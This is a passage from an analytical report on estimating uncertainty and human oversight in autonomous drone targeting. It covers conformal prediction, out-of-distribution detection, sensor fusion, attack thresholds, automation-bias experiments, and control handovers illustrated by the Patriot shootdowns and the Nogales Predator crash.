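Both of the top rows average 50 per cent, but probably for different reasons. Models that split sharply have learned different rules, and more training might resolve the disagreement. If all the models stay close to 50 per cent, the image may not contain the answer. The bottom row looks the most reassuring, but the engineer would see the same result if all four models made the same mistake.

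Huang and Mayer found such a case when they made 16 variants of their aircraft software by varying its final layer. Disagreement among the variants was high for the A220 and A350 (0.387) and low for the A330 and 787 (0.047), which fits their account of the two confusions. But the software never correctly identified the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet with few training examples, and disagreement there was only 0.084 because the variants consistently gave it the same wrong label.

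*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a measure of this problem called average wrong agreement, the share of all pairwise comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. In the paper's small example, five models each classify three pictures, which gives 30 comparisons. The two models give the same wrong answer in 12 of them, so the average wrong agreement is 0.4. An engineer can calculate this only for pictures with known answers, so it can't be calculated for the vehicle now on the screen.

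The method assumes that the models will make different mistakes. If they were all trained on the same pictures of dry roads, they may well make the same mistakes in snow. Running many models is also difficult on a small aircraft because, as *UfM* (2026) notes, ten models need ten training runs, ten sets of stored weights and ten calculations for every picture. *UfM* measures how uncertain a model's distance estimates are by checking how far the estimates disagree across overlapping views from a moving camera. A drone that circles a vehicle could do something similar, and a new angle might also reveal what a tree had hidden.

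### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels in place of a single one, together with a guaranteed coverage rate, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, tested it on frames from aerial videos of seven kinds of scene, including fires, floods and traffic collisions. In its simplest form, with a target of 90 per cent, it works like this:

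1. Set aside labelled pictures that played no part in training. The study used 261.
2. Score each picture as 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the true label. A high score means that the software did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 261 pictures, this is the 236th. Call it q.
4. For a new picture, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

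Over 50 random divisions of the data, the smallest of the three models averaged 91 per cent coverage and 1.75 labels per set. The lowest coverage in any trial was 83 per cent. This is consistent with the guarantee, because each trial had only 112 test pictures and chance alone would produce some results that low. The sets can also show a human reviewer which possibilities to compare, such as "fire" and "traffic collision", which the method returned for a collision in fiery light.

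The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. But the new pictures must come from the same mix as the ones set aside. Snow, a new region or a repainted vehicle breaks that condition. So does a change in how common each label is, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed by resampling its test pictures. Such a change matters because the guaranteed rate is an average over all cases and need not hold for any one class. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the same warning about subgroups.

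Even a valid coverage guarantee may not tell the supervisor how likely an alert is to be right. Each alert from the invented drone can be treated as a set that contains only "target", and each dismissal as a set that contains only "civilian". These sets include the true label for 978.4 of 1,000 vehicles, a coverage of 97.8 per cent, but only 48 per cent of the "target" sets are right. Separate guarantees for targets and civilian vehicles would not solve this, because the software already covers 90 per cent of the targets and 98 per cent of the civilian vehicles. Those figures give the probability of a correct label when the type of vehicle is known, whereas the supervisor needs the probability that a vehicle is a target when the software has issued an alert.

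High coverage rates also require enough examples. For 99 per cent coverage, the formula requires at least 99 pictures, and with fewer the method has to include every label. To calibrate on targets alone, the invented drone's engineers would need the targets from five searches. Box positions need the same treatment as labels, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). Even if the label is correct, a box that also takes in the neighbouring car could put its driver at risk.

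### Unfamiliar inputs

Engineers should be suspicious of a picture unlike anything in the training data, and software can look for such pictures automatically. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested one method at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, using radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Just before naming a vehicle, the model reduces the picture to a list of 256 numbers. The method treats each list as a vector, scales it to a standard length, and measures its distance from the nearest vector in a reference set. It flags any new picture whose distance exceeds a limit, set so that only 1 per cent of the reference pictures exceed it.

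The models had trained on simulated images with heavy artificial noise. Across the four that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, the results were:

| Test pictures | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
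| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of unrelated small objects | 100% | Not applicable |

The method flagged every photograph of an unrelated object. But it also flagged more of the clean simulated pictures than of the real ones, even though the models identified the clean ones more accurately. At the steep angle, the model with the most flagged pictures was also the most accurate, though that comparison used only 114 pictures. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method cannot replace measuring accuracy.

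That conclusion is sound, but the flags had some value. On real pictures from similar angles, all four models did 10 to 24 percentage points worse on flagged pictures than on the rest. A flag would therefore give the supervisor good reason to look again. The absence of a flag would not justify much confidence, because the models still misnamed 8 to 24 per cent of the real pictures that the method had passed as familiar. A well-made dummy would probably also go unflagged, since its maker wants it to look like the vehicles in the training data.

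Abraham and colleagues proposed that a drone respond to such warnings by lowering its autonomy and asking a person, but left the full implementation to future work. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, still lists measuring uncertainty and handling unfamiliar inputs among the field's future tasks.

### Adding a second sensor

Bayes' rule shows how new evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in odds, which compare the number of cases for and against:

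new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence from a target / chance of this evidence from a non-target)

Before an alert, the odds that a vehicle on the invented road is a target are 20 to 980. The software sends an alert for 90 per cent of targets and 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, so an alert multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.02 = 45. The odds after an alert are 18 to 19.6, which is a 48 per cent probability that the vehicle is a target.

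If the drone has a second sensor of equal quality whose errors are independent of the first sensor's, and it also reports a match, the odds become 18 × 0.90 to 19.6 × 0.02, or 16.2 to 0.392, and the probability rises to about 98 per cent. If the second sensor reports no match, the odds become 18 × 0.10 to 19.6 × 0.98, and the probability falls to about 9 per cent. But a team that requires two matches will find 16.2 of the 20 targets on average, down from 18.

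If the second sensor always errs on the same cases as the first, it reports a match for exactly the same 37.6 vehicles. Its agreement was certain in advance, so the evidence multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 48 per cent. Most real pairs of sensors fall somewhere between the extremes. This table assumes that the second sensor keeps its 2 per cent false alarm rate overall but repeats a varying share of the first sensor's false alerts:

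| Share of false alerts repeated | Targets with two matches | Civilian vehicles with two matches | Probability of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 16.2 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 10% | 16.2 | 2.0 | 89% |
| 50% | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| 100% (same errors throughout) | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |

Dependence of only 10 per cent raises the chance of error from about 2 per cent to about 11 per cent. An engineer who tests each sensor separately will not notice this, because each sensor's detection and false alarm rates are the same in the first three rows. The engineer has to test the sensors on the same vehicles in the same trials and count how often they are wrong together.

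Evidence from other fields suggests that errors are rarely independent. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining the forecasts of a group of disease models cut the error by 34 per cent. The cut would have been 97 per cent if the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on one set of tests and 60 per cent on another. The more accurate models had more errors in common.

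Neither result gives a number for cameras. An infrared camera and an ordinary one measure different things, so the pair could well do better than two programs that read the same picture. But a civilian lorry on a military chassis may have the same shape and hot engine as the target, and a tree can block both views.

### The threshold for an attack

How high should the probability be before an attack makes sense? Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a target, Cw the cost of a wrong attack and Cm the cost of a missed target. The expected cost of attacking is (1 − p) × Cw, and the expected cost of holding back is p × Cm. Attacking has the lower expected cost if:

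(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm, which means p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for attacking is 99/(99 + 1), or 99 per cent. A single alert on the invented road, at 48 per cent, would not justify an attack even if the two errors were equally bad, because the threshold would then be 50 per cent. Two independent matches give odds of about 41 to 1, which is still below the 99 to 1 that a 99 per cent threshold requires.

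The threshold should also rise with the number of people at risk. If a wrong attack would kill forty people instead of one and the harm rose in proportion, the ratio would be 3,960 to 1 and the threshold about 99.97 per cent. In line with this reasoning, the Air Force investigator of the Kabul strike recommended that strike teams assess whether civilians, and children in particular, are present, because their presence makes a mistake more severe.

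Most tests cannot supply enough evidence to support such high thresholds. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 identifications without an error to support a claim of 99 per cent, and about 12,000 to support 99.97 per cent. A detector with an average calibration error of 5 percentage points could not reliably distinguish 99 per cent from 94. The formula also omits the option of waiting. If the drone can watch the lorry for another minute at little risk, attacking now must also be better than waiting.

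A more basic objection is that lives and military gain cannot be measured on the same scale. Nobody can say how many destroyed lorries equal a dead child, and putting both into one fraction may make a moral judgement look like a measurement. Defenders of the formula can reply that it needs only the ratio between the harm of a wrong attack and that of a missed target, and that any rule for when to attack implies such a ratio. A commander who would attack at 90 per cent certainty acts as if a wrong attack were at most nine times as bad as a missed target.

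This reply shows that the trade-off is hard to avoid, but not that any particular ratio is right. An armed force could instead cap the probability of a wrong attack at 1 per cent, which produces the same 99 per cent threshold without assigning a value to the target. Someone would still have to choose 1 per cent over 0.1 per cent, and the stricter cap would let more targets escape. It seems best for engineers to use the formula to show what threshold each ratio implies, and to leave the choice of ratio to the people accountable for it. An attack that meets the threshold could still be unlawful.

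### Uncertainty about the team

All these calculations concern the vehicle and the sensors. The relation that Lawless proposes concerns the team itself, and it has the form of the uncertainty principle in physics:

Δ(structure) × Δ(performance) = c

The structural term is the entropy a team produces through the way its members fit together, roughly its internal friction. The performance term is the entropy it produces in carrying out its mission, which he expects to reach a maximum in a good team. A badly matched crew never reaches its best, because friction uses up energy that a well-matched crew can mostly put into the task.

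The equation does not quite support this reading. If the product is constant, halving the uncertainty about structure doubles the uncertainty about performance. The crew's results would become harder to predict, which does not mean they would improve.

Lawless does not know the value of c, but a prediction could still be possible without it. If c stayed the same when a crew changed one member, engineers could compare the crew before and after, and c would cancel out. They would first need a way to measure both kinds of entropy in a drone crew, and then trials to show that their product stays constant. Lawless supports the relation with qualitative examples, such as company mergers and authoritarian governments, which cannot provide the method of measurement or the trial evidence. Even a successful measurement would describe the spread of a crew's performance, not the probability that the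 lorry on the screen is a target.

The relation leads Lawless to caution that coercion can also keep a team's structural entropy low, and that an infiltrator succeeds by causing as little friction as possible. A crew that works smoothly may therefore be well matched, intimidated or deceived. If nobody on the invented drone's crew questions an alert, their silence alone is no reason to put the probability above 48 per cent.

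## Estimating how often a human supervisor catches an error

A supervisor is a second check on the software, and engineers have to measure how well this check works, just as they measure the software's detection and false alarm rates. On the invented road, the supervisor receives an average of 37.6 alerts per search, and 19.6 of them show civilian vehicles. Suppose that the supervisor rejects 80 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the true ones (both figures are invented). Each search would then produce:

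- 19.6 × 0.20 = 3.9 wrong approvals
- 18 × 0.95 = 17.1 right approvals

The supervisor's review greatly improves accuracy, from 48 per cent of alerts being right to 81 per cent of approvals. However, the supervisor mistakenly rejects about one real target per search, and the drone would still attack almost four civilian vehicles per search. The 81 per cent is also far below the 99 per cent threshold that applies if a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target.

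The engineer needs both rejection rates, because a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error but never approve a target. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects intrusions into drone systems, uses a similar pair of measures to distinguish justified reliance on the machine from blind reliance.

Both rates depend on whether the supervisor has enough time to study the picture and few enough other tasks to concentrate on it. Training helps more if it includes false alerts as well as real targets. Independent information, such as data from a second sensor, can reveal an error that isn't visible in the picture. The supervisor also needs the authority to refuse, since someone who has to justify every rejection to a commander, but never an approval, will probably approve more. Finally, the supervisor's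 trust has to match the machine's reliability. Most of the experiments have tested this last condition.

### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

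*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone strikes that tested for automation bias. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, and the instructions had warned participants that errors could kill children.

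| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants were right less than half the time after the robot disagreed, because they abandoned so many correct answers. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. Participants changed 67.9 per cent of their answers in response to a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent in response to a plain machine that displayed text. They were more reluctant to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which is the safer tendency.

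The participants' trust in the robot may have been reasonable. They never learned which answers were right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so following it would have seemed sensible. They could have noticed that the robot agreed with them only half the time, but this was weak evidence that its answers were random. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, would have agreed with people in the first experiment about 8 times in 12, while the random one agreed 6 times. A drone supervisor may be in a similar position, because crews do not always find out who was in the vehicle.

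Holbrook and colleagues did not test whether people would have deferred as readily to a human adviser. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared human and AI advisers in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Respondents changed their answers most often for the human when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing.

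Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found almost no difference between robot and human advisers after a much longer acquaintance. They had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imagined war. About 49 per cent of those with a robot changed their choice after its advice, as did about 48 per cent of those with a human. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended the opposite. The results suggest that much of what looks like automation bias is ordinary deference to an adviser, and that putting another person between the software and the supervisor would not remove it. They do not measure how often cadets catch errors, because the question had no right answer.

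### Skill, training and trust

People who are good at a task rely less on advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, respondents who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after 18 per cent of the AI's recommendations, while those who got none right changed them after more than 25 per cent. The predicted rate of changing answers also varied with knowledge of AI, rising from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent among those in the middle, then falling to 16 per cent among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a supervisor more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

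Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of trials and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, and they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against the civilians' 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause.

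The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would mean that cadets were no less averse to algorithms than civilians. That figure looks unreliable. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 45 per cent of rounds, there should be about 1,580 trials in all, which is close to the 1,592 the paper counts. The count therefore seems to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's, so they had no reason to change it. If so, the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent figures are also too low as estimates of how often people abandoned a right answer, because they include people who had already made the AI's mistake.

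The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser was "extensively tested" (8.5 per cent) as when told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the description made little difference to the civilians. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting a description, although Kahn and colleagues interpret their response as well-calibrated trust. Well-trained supervisors may likewise believe an armed force that tells them the drone's software has passed extensive tests, so those tests should cover the conditions on the road they are watching.

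Supervisors can also trust software too much because it is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose that better software cuts the invented false alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, so the supervisor sees only about two false alerts per search. Suppose also that the supervisor relaxes and rejects half of them instead of 80 per cent. The team as a whole would still be safer, with about one wrong approval per search instead of 3.9, even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of the false alerts.

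Some work from 2026 also suggests that a machine's help benefits people least when the machine is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), the human scientist detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors that supporting AI agents made in three experiments. These figures are low partly because the agents caught many errors themselves.

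Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Drone crews have more training than online volunteers, but they also work long shifts, under orders and sometimes under fire. Experienced crews can still make mistakes, as the confirmation bias in the Kabul strike shows. In other fields, people both over-rely and under-rely on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance more common, though this varies a good deal with context. An engineer can use the experiments to identify conditions that are likely to make a supervisor worse at catching errors, but the 80 per cent figure has to come from trials with the actual crew, screen and software.

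### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. People were supervising the system in both cases, but the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident shows how limited that supervision was.

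The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's electronic identification was not working. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, rather than on identifying false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited its view of the wider airspace. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

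So the crew had the authority to refuse but lacked the time, independent information and training that would have given them a reason to. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. In their account, an error in an automated aid started the cascade, and the organisation's habit of defaulting to automatic settings made it easier. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance, describing the operating protocol as largely automatic.

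The low base rate of enemy missiles made the problem worse. According to the board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, so nearly everything the batteries detected was friendly.

Crews should not simply distrust their machines. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The hypothetical drone's supervisor cannot make that particular error, because they can act only on alerts.

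### How many drones one person can supervise

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses air traffic control as an example and names heavy workload and unclear responsibilities as two ways oversight can fail. Workload can be measured, while unclear responsibilities call for better procedures.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance fell significantly on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain compare this with studies in which air traffic controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11, and suggest that performance starts to fall sharply once a person is busy more than about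 70 per cent of the time.

That threshold is more useful than the number of missiles, because it can be applied to other tasks. Suppose that a search by the invented drone takes two hours and that the supervisor needs one minute for each alert:

- One drone: 37.6/120 = 31 per cent busy
- Two drones: 63 per cent
- Three drones: 94 per cent

On these figures, one person could supervise two drones but not three. Even two may be too many at times, because alerts do not arrive evenly. If a convoy of similar lorries sets off ten alerts in two minutes, the supervisor has 12 seconds for each. An engineer should therefore measure the rejection rates at the busiest moments as well as over the whole search.

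Giving a supervisor more drones to watch can also lower the catch rate. If the 80 per cent figure comes from trials in which each supervisor watched one drone, it does not apply to a supervisor watching three.

### Estimating human error without a trial

When a system is still being designed and there is no crew to test, human reliability analysis can estimate error probabilities from the features of a task. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) describes one widely used method, written for nuclear power plants. The method starts with a standard error probability, 1 in 100 for a task that requires diagnosis. The analyst then grades eight factors, including time, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the displays, and multiplies the probability by a number for each grade.

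Approving or rejecting an alert is a kind of diagnosis. If the analyst judges that the time is barely adequate (×10) and the task moderately complex (×2), and leaves the other factors at their normal value of 1, the result is:

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.20

This would mean that the supervisor approves 20 per cent of false alerts and rejects 80 per cent, as in the invented example. But another analyst could reasonably call the task highly complex, which has a multiplier of 5. The estimate then becomes 0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.50, and the estimated number of wrong approvals rises by a factor of 2.5, from 3.9 to 9.8 per search.

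The method's main weakness for new tasks is that its starting probability and multipliers describe operators who follow established procedures in a control room. Nobody has comparable records of people judging the output of image-recognition software, so analysts have little evidence for which grade to assign. The method is still good for comparing designs, since a design that gives the supervisor more time will score better whichever analyst applies it. Its absolute error rates for a drone are placeholders until someone runs a trial.

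### Images that fool both the software and the supervisor

Even a trial can give the wrong rejection rate if its vehicles differ from those that trigger the software's false alerts. Suppose that the engineers showed the supervisor a random selection of civilian traffic, mostly buses and small cars, and the supervisor rejected 80 per cent of it. The supervisor would probably reject a smaller share of the software's false alerts, because those are the vehicles that look most like the target, in the dustiest pictures, and they are hard for people to identify too.

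If the supervisor rejects only 50 per cent of those, 19.6 × 0.50 = 9.8 wrong approvals remain per search, and the share of approvals that are right falls from 81 to 64 per cent. The software and the supervisor are the same in both estimates, but the engineer assumed in the first that their checks were independent.

Human reliability analysts have rough formulas for dependence between two successive human errors, and they can also apply these to a machine error followed by a human one. If p is the chance of the second error when the two are independent, the chance after a first error is (1 + 6p)/7 for moderate dependence and (1 + p)/2 for high dependence. The analyst still has to guess which level of dependence applies. With p at 20 per cent, the chance is 31 per cent for moderate dependence and 60 per cent for high dependence, or 6.2 and 11.8 wrong approvals per search.

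A better method is to measure the dependence directly by testing supervisors on false alerts that the software has produced. If they rejected 80 out of 100, the 95 per cent range for the rejection rate would be about 71 to 87 per cent, which corresponds to between 2.5 and 5.7 wrong approvals per search. Collecting 100 false alerts would take about five searches of the invented road.

Dependence can also grow with time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and did not improve over the later trials. A supervisor who learned to recognise the target from the software's alerts could also pick up its mistakes. This is a good reason to train supervisors on pictures labelled independently of the software.

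People and software are less likely to fail together if they look at different things. In the X-ray experiments, the AI agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of structure. The drone's supervisor could gain a similar advantage from a second sensor, or from someone who knows that local traders drive old army lorries. Holbrook and colleagues also suggest making people think about a case before they see the machine's advice. This is hard to do with the invented drone because the alert is itself the advice. The screen would have to mix alerts with vehicles that the software had dismissed, so the supervisor would have more pictures to check.

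### How much of the outcome the supervisor determines

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what a system does. They define the human share as:

human share = H(action, given the machine's output) / H(action)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for a single prediction. The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the system will attack a given vehicle. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the software's output is known, which only the person can account for. If the supervisor approves every alert, the share is 0, because the software's output determines whether the system attacks. The share is 1 if the attacks are unrelated to the software's output.

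For the invented drone, with the supervisor rejecting 80 per cent of false alerts and 5 per cent of true ones:

1. If the software dismisses a vehicle, no attack follows, so no uncertainty remains.
2. If it sends an alert, the supervisor approves 21.0 out of 37.6, or 56 per cent, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits.
3. Alerts concern 3.76 per cent of vehicles, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.0376 × 0.99 = 0.037 bits.
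4. The drone attacks 21.0 of 1,000 vehicles, which has an entropy of 0.147 bits.
5. The human share is 0.037/0.147, or about 25 per cent.

A person approves every attack but determines only about a quarter of the outcome in this sense, because the software has already ruled out 962 of the 1,000 vehicles.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon whose operator can also attack targets that the software has dismissed. The human share fell below 20 per cent when the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to zero when the software was three times as good. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. This seems right, and their assumptions, if anything, favour the operator, who is perfectly rational, knows exactly how good the software is and has separate information about each object,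 whereas the invented drone's supervisor looks at the same picture as the software.

They also find that the human share can be the same whether the operator has to approve an attack or can only veto it. This is because their model leaves out time and assumes that the operator always makes a decision. If the operator is distracted or the radio link is broken, the choice still matters greatly, because an attack that needs approval does not happen, while one that is only subject to a veto goes ahead.

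A more serious limitation is that the measure counts both good and bad influence. If the invented drone's supervisor tossed a coin for each alert, the human share would be about 28 per cent, slightly higher than for the supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the errors. A high share is therefore not evidence of safety. A share near zero is more informative because it means that the supervisor hardly ever changes what the system does, so an engineer should not count that supervisor as a second check.

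## Transfers of control between people, stations and machines

The estimate that the supervisor rejects 80 per cent of false alerts assumes that the supervisor has been watching the road for a while and knows what the drone is doing. This will not always be true on a long flight, because crews change shifts, one ground station passes the aircraft to another, and software takes over from people or returns control to them. Hobbs notes in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a review from NASA's Ames research centre, that handovers raise the risk of human error in air traffic control, aircraft maintenance and medicine, and appear to do the same in drone operations.

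### The steps of a transfer

An engineer can break a transfer of control into five steps and ask how each could fail:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fault, a command or the end of a shift starts the transfer | One side misses it and has a wrong belief about the current mode |
| Offer | The side in control reports the state of the aircraft, weapon and task | The report leaves something out, and the receiver takes over without understanding the situation |
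| Acceptance | The receiver agrees to take control | Each side thinks the other has control, and nobody does |
| Confirmation | Both sides check that their settings agree | A control on the new station is in a different position |
| Release | The old side stops sending commands | An early release leaves nobody in control, and a late one leaves two in control |

Suppose the invented drone's tracking software loses a vehicle behind some trees and returns control of the camera to the supervisor. The lost track triggers the transfer, and an alarm offers the supervisor control. The supervisor accepts by taking the camera control, and the screen confirms manual mode. The software should release the camera only after that confirmation. If it releases the camera as soon as the alarm sounds, nobody steers the camera until the supervisor reacts. A supervisor who misses the alarm may believe the software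 is still following the vehicle when the camera has drifted to another one.

Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, told a workshop of the US National Academies that operators are less likely to be able to take over as automation becomes more extensive and reliable. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), a field study of delivery drones in New York State, found few differences in operators' awareness between levels of autonomy, but it covered too few highly autonomous flights to be strong evidence against Endsley's claim.

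When a person hands control to the machine, a single command, such as an order to circle, usually serves as both trigger and offer. The software accepts it, the screen confirms the new mode, and the person lets go of the controls. One pilot quoted by Hobbs put an aircraft into a holding pattern and saw it turn the opposite way. The pilot overrode it and tried again, with the same result. Such surprises are harder to sort out over a satellite link, where a second or more can pass before the pilot sees any response. Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, warn that people often act on stale data because of such delays. A supervisor who sees no response may take the controls back just as the software starts to act, so that both are steering.

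The risks of transferring control between stations depend on whether the new station accepts control before or after the old one releases it. In what Hobbs calls "make before you break", both stations can send commands for a time, and two pilots may try to fly the aircraft at once. In "break before you make", the old station disconnects first, and nobody can send a command for several seconds or longer. A seamless transfer switches control instantly and avoids both problems, but it can still go wrong at the confirmation step. During one ground check, the first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the receiving station had the power at 80 per cent and the brake off. The aircraft jumped its chocks when control switched.

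For the hypothetical drone, a gap in control before approval only delays the decision, but if the gap occurs while a weapon is in the air, no person can call off the strike.

At a shift change, the scheduled time triggers the transfer, and the outgoing supervisor offers control by briefing the replacement. The replacement accepts and repeats the main points as confirmation, and the outgoing supervisor leaves. The settings usually stay the same because the station does, but some of the outgoing supervisor's knowledge may be lost. If the outgoing supervisor has already rejected two alerts about the same trader's lorry and forgets to mention it, the replacement will treat the third as new. A fresh crew can also notice problems in things the previous crew has stopped checking. Hobbs describes a handover at which the incoming operators found that the aircraft's plan for a lost radio link would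 have flown it into terrain.

### The Nogales crash

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched control from one console to another. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes the handoff almost second by second.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on whether the console controlled the aircraft or the camera. On the aircraft console, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the camera console, the lever normally stayed in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris.

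The pilot's console had failed to connect with the aircraft before take-off. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, and both then worked. The flight left almost two hours late. The accident pilot flew from 19:00 to 21:00 and took over again at 03:00 after what he called a normal briefing. Soon afterwards his lower screen went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the other console, and the agent left the station.

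The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching control positions before the switch. Under the agency's procedures, the technician should have acted as co-pilot, but this did not happen. The pilot later said that he was in a hurry. He did not use the checklist or move the lever forward, and the recorders show what followed:

- 03:32:57: control passes to the camera console
- 03:32:58: the lever is in the position that stops the engine
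- 03:33:01: an engine-out warning appears
- 03:33:15: the camera picture is lost
- 03:35:03: all telemetry and video are lost

The pilot noticed the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought the alarm meant they had lost the satellite link. The pilot also believed the new console had frozen. He and the technician decided to shut down the ground transmitter, because losing the link should have made the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route, but it could not climb without engine power. It glided below the transmitter's line of sight and hit the ground at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

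Shortly after the transmitter went off, an instructor came in and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, the console had not frozen, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly identified the problem.

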